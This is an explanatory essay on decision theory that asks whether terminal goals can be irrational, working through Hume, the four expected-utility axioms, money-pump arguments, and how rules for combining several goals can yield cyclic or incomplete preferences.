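# Can terminal goals be irrational? What the axioms of expected utility demand of a set of final values

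## Terminal goals, preferences and the four axioms

A terminal goal, also called a final goal or final value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants only because it serves another goal. We can criticise an instrumental goal on rational grounds, since the thing wanted may not serve its purpose. Whether we can criticise a terminal goal on rational grounds is a harder question, and the philosopher David Hume held that we cannot. Expected utility theory, the standard modern account of rational choice under uncertainty, seems to allow one exception. It sets no limit on what an agent may want, but it requires the agent's preferences to fit together in certain ways, so preferences that are each acceptable on their own might still be irrational in combination.

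In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume illustrated the difference between means and ends by imagining a man who explains why he exercises. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to be healthy because sickness hurts, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume argued that the reasons must stop somewhere, because one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another without end. The argument establishes that anyone who wants anything has at least one terminal goal, but not how many they have.

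Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* puts the same distinction into mathematical form. A man's sister has pneumonia. The outcome in which she lives has utility 1, and the one in which she dies has utility 0. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. An action's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the action, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Her survival, the terminal goal, appears in the utilities, while penicillin appears only in the probabilities. If the brother came to believe that penicillin was poison, he would stop wanting to give it, but what he wants for its own sake would not change.

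A goal can be terminal without being the most important one. A person may enjoy birdsong for its own sake and still give it up at once to fetch penicillin.

### Hume on what reason can fault

The classic statement of Hume's position is in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike. He argued that to be contrary to reason is to be false, and that an idea is false when it fails to match the thing it represents. But a passion represents nothing. A man's anger is no more a picture of something than his thirst or his height is. So a passion cannot be false, and therefore cannot be contrary to reason.

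Hume allowed two cases in which a judgement that comes with a passion is false. A man may fear or hope for something that does not exist, or he may choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the mistake is, strictly speaking, in the judgement and not the passion. Without such a mistake, he thought, a preference is not contrary to reason, even if someone prefers "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Hume added that it is no more contrary to reason to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater good.

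The premise that passions represent nothing is open to doubt, since anger is normally anger at somebody for something. But the conclusion can survive without it, because a person who wants knowledge for its own sake has not thereby asserted anything that the facts could refute. The conclusion is still uncomfortable in some cases. Adrian Piper, in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, recalls John Rawls's example of a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass, and adds Howard Hughes, who in his last years kept himself drugged and alone in a sealed, dark room, watching old films. Such ends strike many people as irrational in some sense, though that sense is hard to state.

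Nearly all of Hume's examples concern one preference at a time. He described reason as checking each passion against the facts, and did not ask whether it could also check passions against each other. Modern decision theory addresses that question. Moderate Humeans accept that no single preference is irrational, but depart from Hume in holding that some patterns of preferences are.

### Goals, sets of goals and overall preference

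A goal is a want, such as a desire for knowledge, while a preference is a comparison between options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent who prefers one option to another considers the first more desirable or more worthy of choice. Some economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose, but most philosophers take them to be judgements that explain choices. The question of whether preferences can be irrational is more interesting on the philosophers' reading.

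The options in expected utility theory are prospects, also called lotteries. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, and a final outcome as a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If curing the sister would also destroy the Earth, then "sister lives" is not a final outcome, because it omits something her brother cares about. "Sister lives and the Earth is destroyed" is closer to being one.

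Suppose a woman wants knowledge and friendship, both for their own sake, and must choose between a year at a remote research station and a year in her home town. Each want is a goal, and together they form her set of goals. The set doesn't settle which year she should prefer, because it doesn't specify how much friendship a given gain in knowledge is worth to her. To rank the years, she needs a combination rule, which turns the comparisons on each goal into a single ranking. She might score each year on each goal and add up the weighted scores, or let knowledge decide and use friendship only to break ties. The resulting ranking is her overall preference.

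The axioms of expected utility theory are conditions on an agent's overall preferences, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single goal, such as wanting knowledge, is transitive. One can ask whether a ranking of prospects by knowledge alone would satisfy the axioms, but that treats knowledge as if it were the agent's only goal. The axioms therefore imply nothing about a set of goals until someone specifies how the agent combines them.

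### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as preferable as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both hold. {pA, (1−p)B} stands for a prospect that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be prospects. An agent's preferences are coherent when they satisfy the following four axioms.

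Completeness: for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two prospects. Someone choosing between an apple and an orange must prefer one of them or be exactly indifferent. The axiom rules out a preferential gap, in which neither is true. Gustafsson distinguishes a gap from indifference by making one option slightly worse. An agent who was exactly indifferent will prefer the orange if the apple has a small blemish, while an agent with a gap may still be unable to rank the two.

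The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes some gaps in an agent's preferences that close in exactly one way once the agent has learned or reflected more, and others that could close in several ways. Some gaps never close, perhaps because the options differ in respects that the agent cannot compare. For example, a person may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that the agent could fill the gaps without violating any other requirement of rationality.

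Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity requires that a traveller who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. A standard counterexample uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before it. Nobody can taste one grain, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet he prefers the first cup to the last. Real people do have such preferences, but it is a separate question whether a rational agent could. The best-known argument that it could not is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves it worse off than it could have been.

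Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ∼ B.

The continuity axiom requires that some gamble between the best and the worst of three outcomes be exactly as good as the middle one. Let A be a gain of $10, B no change and C death. Then there must be some risk of death so small that the agent would accept it for $10. Many people balk at this. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, at a tiny risk of being killed by a car. That shows how people behave, but someone who gives life absolute priority could answer that people ought to leave the note.

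Independence: for any C and any p greater than 0, A ≽ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≽ {pB, (1−p)C}.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two an agent prefers. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which many people violate this axiom. In one version, an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets. Each row of the table is a prospect.

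| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people strictly prefer L2 to L1, because they do not want to risk getting nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. The same people strictly prefer L3 to L4, because neither lottery guarantees a prize and the bigger prize seems worth a little more risk. But L1 and L2 have the same prize in the last column, and so do L3 and L4. Without that column, the choice between L1 and L2 is the same as the choice between L3 and L4. By independence, anyone who prefers L2 to L1 should prefer L4 to L3.

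### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The four axioms matter together because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, that the agent's preferences cover every prospect over them, and that a lottery whose prizes are lotteries counts as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. Then the preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that

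A ≽ B if and only if Σ p_A(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_B(o)·u(o),

where p_A(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect A and each sum runs over all the outcomes. The agent ranks prospects by expected utility.

We construct u by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. By continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. If the traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a prospect with its matching gamble without changing the prospect's rank. The prospect then reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst, in which the chance of the best is the sum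 of each outcome's probability times its utility. By independence again, a greater chance of the best is better. Completeness and transitivity extend the comparison to every pair of prospects.

Conversely, an agent that ranks prospects by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Its ranking is complete and transitive because real numbers are ordered, and it satisfies continuity and independence because expected utility is a probability-weighted average.

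Allais's case shows how a violation blocks the construction. Preferring L2 to L1 fits expected utility only if 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse inequality. No assignment of utilities to the dollar amounts satisfies both.

The function u is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has 4. The numbers measure only how large the gap between two outcomes is compared with other gaps.

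Yudkowsky's example started with utilities and derived the ranking from them, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started with the ranking and derived the utilities. Their function u therefore describes the agent's preferences and need not correspond to anything the agent consults. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says only that an agent that satisfies the axioms behaves "as if" it were maximizing expected utility. The agent's terminal goals also can't be inferred from u, because the same numbers could come from one goal or from several goals combined.

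The theorem also does not determine what the agent should want. Rawls's grass-counter can satisfy all four axioms if he ranks prospects by the expected number of blades counted. So can a man who would rather lose the world than have his finger scratched, provided the rest of his preferences fit. The theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms either. It proves that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent, so someone who sees nothing wrong with Allais's preferences can accept the proof and still conclude that rational agents need not maximize expected utility.

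### Conflict and incoherence

People often call a person's goals inconsistent when they mean only that the person cannot fully satisfy all of them. Such conflict breaks no axiom. Suppose the woman choosing how to spend her year scores the research station (option a) and her home town (option b) on each of her goals. She gives knowledge weight 2 and friendship weight 1, and her combination rule is to add the weighted scores.

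| | Knowledge | Friendship | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 3 | 1 | 2·3 + 1·1 = 7 |
| Option b | 1 | 4 | 2·1 + 1·4 = 6 |

She ranks a above b for knowledge and b above a for friendship, and overall she prefers a. Suppose she treats the totals as utilities and ranks every prospect by its expected utility. A coin toss between the two years then has an expected utility of 6.5, which places it between them, and the theorem guarantees that her preferences satisfy all four axioms. She may still regret the friendships she gives up, which are a real loss, but that regret isn't a sign that her preferences are incoherent.

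The axioms also don't determine how she should weight her goals, so she has to set the weights herself. With equal weights, the totals would be 4 and 5, and she would coherently prefer her home town. The two options tie when knowledge counts one and a half times as much as friendship. These ratios also depend on how she has scaled the scores. If she measured knowledge in units a tenth the size, its scores would become 30 and 10, and a weight of 0.2 would have the same effect as a weight of 2 did before.

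If a person believes both that the sister will live and that she will not, at least one of the beliefs is false, but two goals can conflict on every occasion without either being mistaken.

Incoherence is a defect in the overall preference. The woman would be incoherent if, taking all her goals into account, she preferred the research station to her home town, her home town to a year at sea, and a year at sea to the research station. This cycle violates transitivity. If it is irrational, the fault may lie in a single terminal goal, in which case Hume was wrong about at least one thing that people can want for its own sake. It may lie in the set, if each goal is acceptable alone but no rational agent could hold them all. Or it may lie in the combination rule, in which case she could repair her preferences by changing the rule, without giving up any of her goals.

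## What money pumps prove about incoherent preferences

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't give a reason to obey its axioms. Money pump arguments are meant to supply one. They suit moderate Humeans because the critic takes the agent's preferences as given, rather than telling it what to want, and tries to show that they will lead it to lose something it cares about.

### A cycle, trade by trade

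Yudkowsky's example is a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and he pays one cent to switch to pineapple. Before the slice arrives, the seller offers to switch it to onion for free, and then to mushroom for free. He accepts both offers, so he ends up with the mushroom slice he would have had anyway and one cent less.

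The customer judged each offer as if it were the last. If he didn't know what was coming, his loss may show only that the seller knew more than he did, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know every offer in advance. But then the customer can escape by reasoning backwards. If he reached the last offer holding onion, he would take mushroom. Accepting onion at the second offer would therefore leave him with mushroom, and he would refuse because he prefers pineapple. The first offer is then a choice between keeping mushroom and paying a cent for pineapple. He pays and ends up with a slice he likes better, so he hasn't been exploited.

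The seller can still exploit the customer with a different series of offers, which Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump. The customer starts with mushroom, and the seller makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the customer accepts one. The table lists the offers from last to first, the order in which the customer has to think about them.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses, he will get |
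|---|---|---|
| Third: swap mushroom for pineapple | pineapple | mushroom |
| Second: swap mushroom for onion | onion | pineapple |
| First: keep mushroom and pay a cent | mushroom, one cent less | onion |

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers pineapple to mushroom. Knowing this, he would accept the second, because he prefers onion to pineapple. So when the seller makes the first offer, he is choosing between paying one cent for mushroom and getting onion. As long as he prefers mushroom to onion by more than a cent, he pays. Yet he could have had the mushroom for nothing by refusing all three offers. The same method works on a cycle of any length, and if small changes in price don't change his preferences, a longer series of offers can cost him more than a million dollars.

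The argument needs several premises besides the cycle:

- The customer knows all the offers in advance, and his preferences stay the same throughout.
- He predicts his own later choices and takes them into account.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options that are still open. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- If the customer prefers one thing to another, he prefers it by some margin, so there is a small price he would pay for it.
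- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Philosophers have questioned the premise about prediction, because the customer may have no grounds to trust his judgement at a point he could reach only by choosing irrationally. The Upfront Money Pump avoids this difficulty. Suppose he reached the third offer without making a mistake. He would still be rational there and would take pineapple, so refusing onion a moment earlier would have been a mistake after all. By the same reasoning, he cannot reach the second offer without a mistake. So he must accept the first offer.

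The last premise explains why it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a seller. Gustafsson thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. He doesn't claim that cyclic preferences do much harm in practice.

### The agent who sticks to a plan

The customer would also keep his cent if he decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. Philosophers call this resolute choice. But it is hard to explain why he would refuse the third offer, when he is holding mushroom and prefers pineapple.

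He might act against his preference, but then he takes what he considers worse overall. Or making the plan might have changed his preferences, so that he now likes mushroom better than pineapple. His preferences are then no longer cyclic, which Gustafsson counts as a victory for the argument. If making the plan left him unable to accept, he had a way to bind himself that was not among his original options, and the seller could make it too expensive to use. He might also care about keeping to plans for its own sake, but that changes the outcomes and raises the separate question of how finely an agent may describe them.

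A defender of resolute choice can say that the plan was worth making, since it gets the customer his mushroom for nothing. Gustafsson agrees that this is a reason at the start, but denies that it is still one at the third offer, when the customer can have pineapple and prefers it. Anyone who thinks we should judge a plan as a whole will disagree with him, and so will reject the premise of separability.

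The essay *Rational choice* proposes a more lenient test of rationality. An agent fails it only if its choices can lead it to an outcome that it would not have chosen directly from everything available at the start, because we could then argue the agent out of its choices by its own standards. The essay gives the example of someone with cyclic preferences about accepting small electric shocks for money. He prefers $2 and one volt to nothing, and $4 and two volts to $2 and one volt, but he prefers nothing to $4 and two volts. Whichever he gets, he prefers one of the others, so this can't count against any particular outcome. If he would be content with any of the three in a direct choice, he passes the test.

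The test gives a different answer from Gustafsson's for the pizza customer. Suppose he would be content with any of the three slices if all were available, but would never choose to pay for a mushroom slice that he could have for free. He then refuses to pay the cent and ends up with onion. Gustafsson would object that the customer foresees this and would rather pay a cent for mushroom than get onion. The disagreement is about whether he should compare the paid-for mushroom with everything on the original menu or only with what he will get if he refuses.

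Gustafsson also has a pump for agents who follow this sort of policy. A customer holds a ticket that gives him an equal chance of each slice. He can pay one cent now to keep the ticket and receive no further offers. If he refuses, the seller waits for the draw and then offers, for two cents, to swap the winning slice for the one he prefers to it. He would accept the swap whichever slice he won, but the three possible swaps together still leave him with an equal chance of each slice, minus two cents. Foreseeing this, he pays the one cent. Avoiding outcomes he wouldn't have chosen doesn't prevent the loss, because he would have chosen the free ticket over both outcomes now available. This is perhaps the clearest case against cyclic preferences, because each swap gives him a slice he prefers without improving his overall chances.

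### The pump against preferential gaps

A preferential gap is harder to exploit. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, gives the example of a woman who has a Fabergé egg and prefers neither it nor her long-lost wedding album, even if one of them comes with a dollar less. Suppose someone offers to swap her egg for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg with a dollar less. Since she doesn't prefer what she gives up in either swap, she may accept both and end up with the egg she started with and one dollar less.

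But she could refuse either offer without going against any of her preferences. EJT therefore proposes a rule against taking any option that you consider worse than one you turned down earlier. Under this rule, she won't accept the egg with a dollar less because she already turned down the egg, so she keeps the album.

The rule is more attractive because it never makes her choose an option she thinks worse, as EJT proves, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and that she knows the offers in advance and reasons backwards. Suppose she turned down A in order to choose between B and C, and the rule forbids B because she prefers A to B. She must then take C, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers B to C. But in that case, by transitivity, she also prefers A to C. She would then think both B and C worse than A, and with foresight she would not have turned A down.

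Gustafsson has a second pump that is supposed to force her. She starts with the egg, and the offers again stop when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she may get |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth: swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | album, $1 less | egg |
| Third: swap the egg for the album | album | egg, or album with $1 less |
| Second: keep the egg and pay $2 | egg, $2 less | album |
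| First: keep the egg and pay $1 | egg, $1 less | album, or egg with $2 less |

At the fourth offer, she could accept or refuse. Refusing the third might leave her with the album and a dollar less, which is worse than the album, and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. Gustafsson concludes that she must accept the third offer. She could accept or refuse the second, so by the same reasoning she must accept the first. As a result, she pays a dollar for an egg she already had.

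This depends on a principle of precaution, which says that it is irrational to pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and couldn't lead to anything better. Gustafsson derives the principle from the simpler pump. Swapping the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and a dollar less, is irrational, so one of the two swaps must be. He argues that it can't be the second, because by then the egg is gone and she has no preference between the things she can still get. The first swap is therefore irrational, whatever she goes on to do.

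EJT blocks the derivation by denying separability. If a woman follows his rule, having turned down the egg affects what she does next. Gustafsson would reply that the egg is now a sunk cost. He considers a similar policy, under which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart, and he can't see what would be irrational about departing.

Gustafsson and EJT are partly answering different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while EJT asks how advanced artificial agents will behave. EJT therefore needs to show only that such agents could follow the rule and would have good reason to. To answer Gustafsson, a defender of gaps must either show that breaking the rule is irrational or reject the principle of precaution.

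The principle looks vulnerable. Gustafsson applies it even to someone who is certain how she will choose later, and it is odd to tell her to guard against a choice she knows she won't make. A commenter on EJT's essay raised a related objection. Suppose you have a preferential gap between apples and bananas. By the principle, you should take a banana now if refusing would mean choosing later between an apple and a slightly worse banana, even if you would almost certainly not pick the worse banana. That wrongly treats the gap as a tie, which even a tiny risk would break.

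Another commenter objected to the rule by describing an agent who turns down one option for a better gamble and then loses. For example, someone refuses $10 for a ticket that will probably win $100, but the ticket wins nothing. If he is then offered $9, the rule forbids him to take it because he earlier turned down $10. EJT accepted the criticism and restricted the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the refusal. The agent must also remember its past refusals, and each one limits what it may do later. If the woman has turned down the egg for the album, she must act as if she preferred the album to the egg with a dollar less. EJT concedes that after enough varied choices an agent would have to act as if its preferences were complete, though he adds that this might take a very long time or never happen.

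John Wentworth suggested the simpler rule of trading only for something one strictly prefers. This rule also keeps the woman from losing her dollar, but it can make her miss a gain. If she could swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg and an extra dollar, she would refuse the first swap and never get the dollar.

### How the other axioms depend on completeness

The dispute about gaps matters for the other axioms because Gustafsson's arguments for them rely on completeness. His argument for completeness uses none of the other axioms. His argument for transitivity uses completeness, his argument for independence uses completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity uses all three.

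Gustafsson's argument for transitivity needs completeness. A traveller might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but be indifferent between Amsterdam and Cardiff. Her preferences are not transitive, but the pizza pump doesn't apply because they don't form a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson creates a cycle by adding a charge to the trip to Cardiff, small enough that she still prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. The charge breaks the tie, so she now prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she instead had a gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff, which completeness rules out, the charge might not make her prefer Amsterdam, leaving no cycle to exploit.

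Even with indifference, the charge may not break the tie. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a $1 trip to Boston, while preferring the free trip to Boston to the $1 one. Ruling this out assumes a small part of transitivity. Gustafsson answers that this kind of indifference behaves just like a gap, so the four-offer pump works against it, and the principle of precaution is important here too. He also gives a second argument, which uses gambles and doesn't rely on a charge to break the tie.

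In a discussion under EJT's essay, the traveller does have a gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff. She must choose between them, and she knows that if she takes Amsterdam she can pay a cent to change to Bangkok and another cent to change to Cardiff. She foresees that she would pay both, so she would take Cardiff at once, even if it cost her a cent. Without the chance to change later, she might have chosen Amsterdam. So she would pay to avoid having more options. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that she never ends up with something worse than she could have had.

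Gustafsson's pumps against cycles and against a direct reversal of independence don't assume completeness. As an example of such a reversal, suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, but prefers a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff to a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff. She holds a ticket for the first toss and can pay a dollar to keep it and receive no further offers. If she refuses and the coin gives her Amsterdam, someone will offer her Bangkok instead, and she will accept. Refusing therefore amounts to taking the toss between Bangkok and Cardiff, which she likes less, so she pays the dollar, although she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

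A similar pump works against Allais's preferences. Suppose someone who prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4 has a coin toss between L1 and L4, and knows that after the toss she can swap L1 for L2, or L4 for L3, for two cents. She would swap in either case, which amounts to a coin toss between L2 and L3. But that toss has exactly the same chances as the original: 50% for $2,400, 16.5% for $2,500 and 33.5% for nothing. She can foresee paying two cents for no change in her chances, so she pays one cent at the start to avoid being offered the swap. The pump has the same structure as the pizza ticket, and it needs no premise about gaps.

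EJT concludes that if completeness fails, money pumps have not established transitivity, independence or continuity. This is right about the versions of those axioms strong enough for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But on Gustafsson's other premises, an agent with incomplete preferences must still avoid cycles, direct reversals of independence and Allais's preferences.

The money-pump argument for continuity is the weakest, even if we accept completeness. Someone who won't accept even the smallest risk of death for $10 would pay some fixed amount to remove any such risk, however small. A seller can therefore collect that amount in exchange for almost nothing, though the buyer does gain safety from something she regards as incomparably worse than the payment. Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument" and admits that its main premise may be less plausible than the rule against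 paying for what one could keep for free. He also notes that some preferences violate continuity but satisfy the other three axioms and can never lead to a sure loss.

### Whether there is a coherence theorem

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They say that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. EJT went through the theorems they cite and found none with this conclusion.

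Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, refers to losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to tying preferences to losses, because it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximizing expected utility, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on premises, such as separability, that one can deny without contradiction.

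Several commenters thought the essay's title was misleading, because these are theorems about coherence in an ordinary sense of the word. One compared the title to denying that there are impossibility theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim about dominated strategies.

A weaker theorem may be available. Another commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it had several utility functions. It prefers A to B only when A ranks higher on all of them, and it has a gap in its preferences where the rankings conflict. EJT replied that this roughly matches an existing result. The agent would then have a range of exchange rates between its goals instead of a single rate.

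### Whether the agent has a reason to change

All these pumps assume that the agent minds the loss. Gustafsson sees no special connection between money and rationality, and someone who doesn't prefer having more money isn't irrational to give it away. The seller therefore has to charge in something the agent cares about. The pizza customer does care about his cent, but he also prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple and mushroom to onion, so he judges each of the three trades that cost him the cent to be an improvement. Why should his one judgement that he ended up worse off make him change his preferences, rather than those three? A commenter on EJT's essay suggested that such an agent might keep its cycle and stop minding the payment.

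That solution would require the customer to stop caring about more than money, because the seller could charge in time or anything else the customer values and can part with in small amounts. The customer also has no reason to favor a mushroom slice that costs one cent over a free one, since it is worse in one respect and better in none. With onion and pineapple, he presumably has reasons to favor each. If he has to give up one of his judgements, the judgement that the free slice is better is therefore the hardest to give up.

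On a more radical argument, an incoherent agent would have no reason to reform. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will swap $2 for an apple, and the apple for $1, so it seems to value $2 and $1 equally. The same reasoning extends to other sums, and to anything the agent would buy or sell for money. The agent is then implicitly indifferent between everything, much as someone who believes a contradiction is committed to every conclusion. It would therefore value becoming coherent no more than becoming even less coherent.

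The agent can get from $2 to $1 by swaps it doesn't mind, but it doesn't follow that it is indifferent between $2 and $1. Inferring $2 ∼ $1 from $2 ∼ apple and apple ∼ $1 requires transitivity, the axiom in dispute. The agent presumably prefers $2 to $1, in which case its preferences have the same structure as those of the man choosing between Austin and Boston. If rationality requires transitivity, the agent's preferences already violate it, and the agent has a reason to repair them. If rationality doesn't require transitivity, we can't use it to work out what the agent implicitly values. The agent still prefers $2 to $1, so it has something to lose.

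An agent that really was indifferent between everything would also satisfy all four axioms. EJT makes a similar point about a rock, which we can describe as indifferent between all options and therefore as having complete preferences. An agent that followed the chain of indifferences to its end would thus become coherent but lose all its goals.

Less drastic reforms also have drawbacks. As another commenter on EJT's essay observed, an agent that changes its preferences to fit an axiom gives up something it cares about, or some way of caring about it, and this may be worse than losing a cent now and then. Gustafsson could accept that and still claim that cyclic preferences are irrational whether or not the agent ever loses anything by having them, but his claim requires the premise that rationality doesn't depend on luck. Someone who rejects that premise can admit that the pizza customer is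 exploitable and still advise him to keep his preferences and eat somewhere else. If the customer does want to reform, he can't tell from the pump which preference to change, because reversing any one of the three would break the cycle, and he would have lost the same cent whichever of them was the mistake.

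## How consistent goals can combine into inconsistent preferences

The pizza customer's cycle looks arbitrary because nothing explains why he prefers each slice to the next. But several goals that are each consistent can also produce a cycle if a person combines them in certain ways. Other ways of combining the same goals violate other axioms.

Suppose each of an agent's goals, taken alone, would give her a ranking of prospects that satisfies all four axioms. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each goal then has its own utility function. With two goals, we can write an outcome as a pair of utilities, so that (1, 0) has utility 1 for the first goal and 0 for the second. Whether her overall preferences are coherent depends on the rule she uses to combine the goals.

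| Combination rule | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|
| Prefer what is better for most of the goals | transitivity |
| Prefer only what is at least as good for every goal | completeness |
| Let one goal decide and use the others to break ties | continuity |
| Rank each prospect by the goal it serves worst | independence |
| Add up the weighted utilities | none |

### Following the majority of goals

Suppose the woman choosing how to spend her year wants knowledge, friendship and adventure, and is considering the research station, her home town and a year at sea. She ranks the three options differently for each goal.

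| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | station | home town | sea |
| Friendship | home town | sea | station |
| Adventure | sea | station | home town |

Each of these rankings is transitive. But if she prefers whichever option is better for most of her goals, she prefers the station to her home town (for knowledge and adventure), her home town to the sea (for knowledge and friendship), and the sea to the station (for friendship and adventure). In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters.

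Transitivity is the only axiom she violates. Her preferences are complete because, for any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other for at least two of her three goals. They satisfy independence because mixing both prospects with the same third one doesn't change which is better for any goal, so it doesn't change the majority. They satisfy continuity because each goal's expected utility changes gradually as she shifts a gamble's probability from the worse prize to the better one, so the majority can't switch from one option to the other without a tie in between.

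May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, looked for such cycles by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. From highest to lowest, the three partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence, y, z, x in looks, and z, x, y in wealth. The students saw only two partners at a time and had to choose one. Seventeen students, or 27 percent, chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May explained that they had picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

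The percentage alone is weak evidence. Three choices have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so students choosing by coin toss would have produced cycles a quarter of the time. But all 17 of May's cycles ran in the direction that majority rule predicts, while about half of the coin-toss cycles would have run the other way. The other 45 students can't have followed majority rule in all three choices, because that would have produced a cycle. They may have cared more about one criterion than about the others.

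In a more recent experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, and models that assume transitivity fitted their choices better than models that allow cycles. Most people may therefore not choose a partner by majority rule, but anyone who does use it with rankings like these will have cyclic preferences.

The woman can remove the cycle in her preferences without changing her goals, but she has to decide how much each goal matters. Suppose that for each goal the best option has utility 2, the second 1 and the worst 0, and that she adds up the utilities, counting knowledge twice. The station scores 5, her home town 4 and the sea 3.

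### Requiring every goal to agree

If she can't decide how much each goal matters, she might rank one option at least as high as another only when it is at least as good for every goal. With her original two goals, the station is better for knowledge and her home town is better for friendship, so she has a preferential gap between them. Her preferences are still transitive, because if A is at least as good as B for every goal, and B is at least as good as C for every goal, then A is at least as good as C for every goal. But the gap makes her preferences incomplete, and Gustafsson and EJT disagree about whether a seller could exploit her.

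Economists have proved that all preferences of this kind have a similar structure. As Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, recount, Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962, and Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved the result precisely in 2004. If an agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

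A ≽ B if and only if Σ p_A(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_B(o)·u(o) for every u in U.

If U contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility theory.

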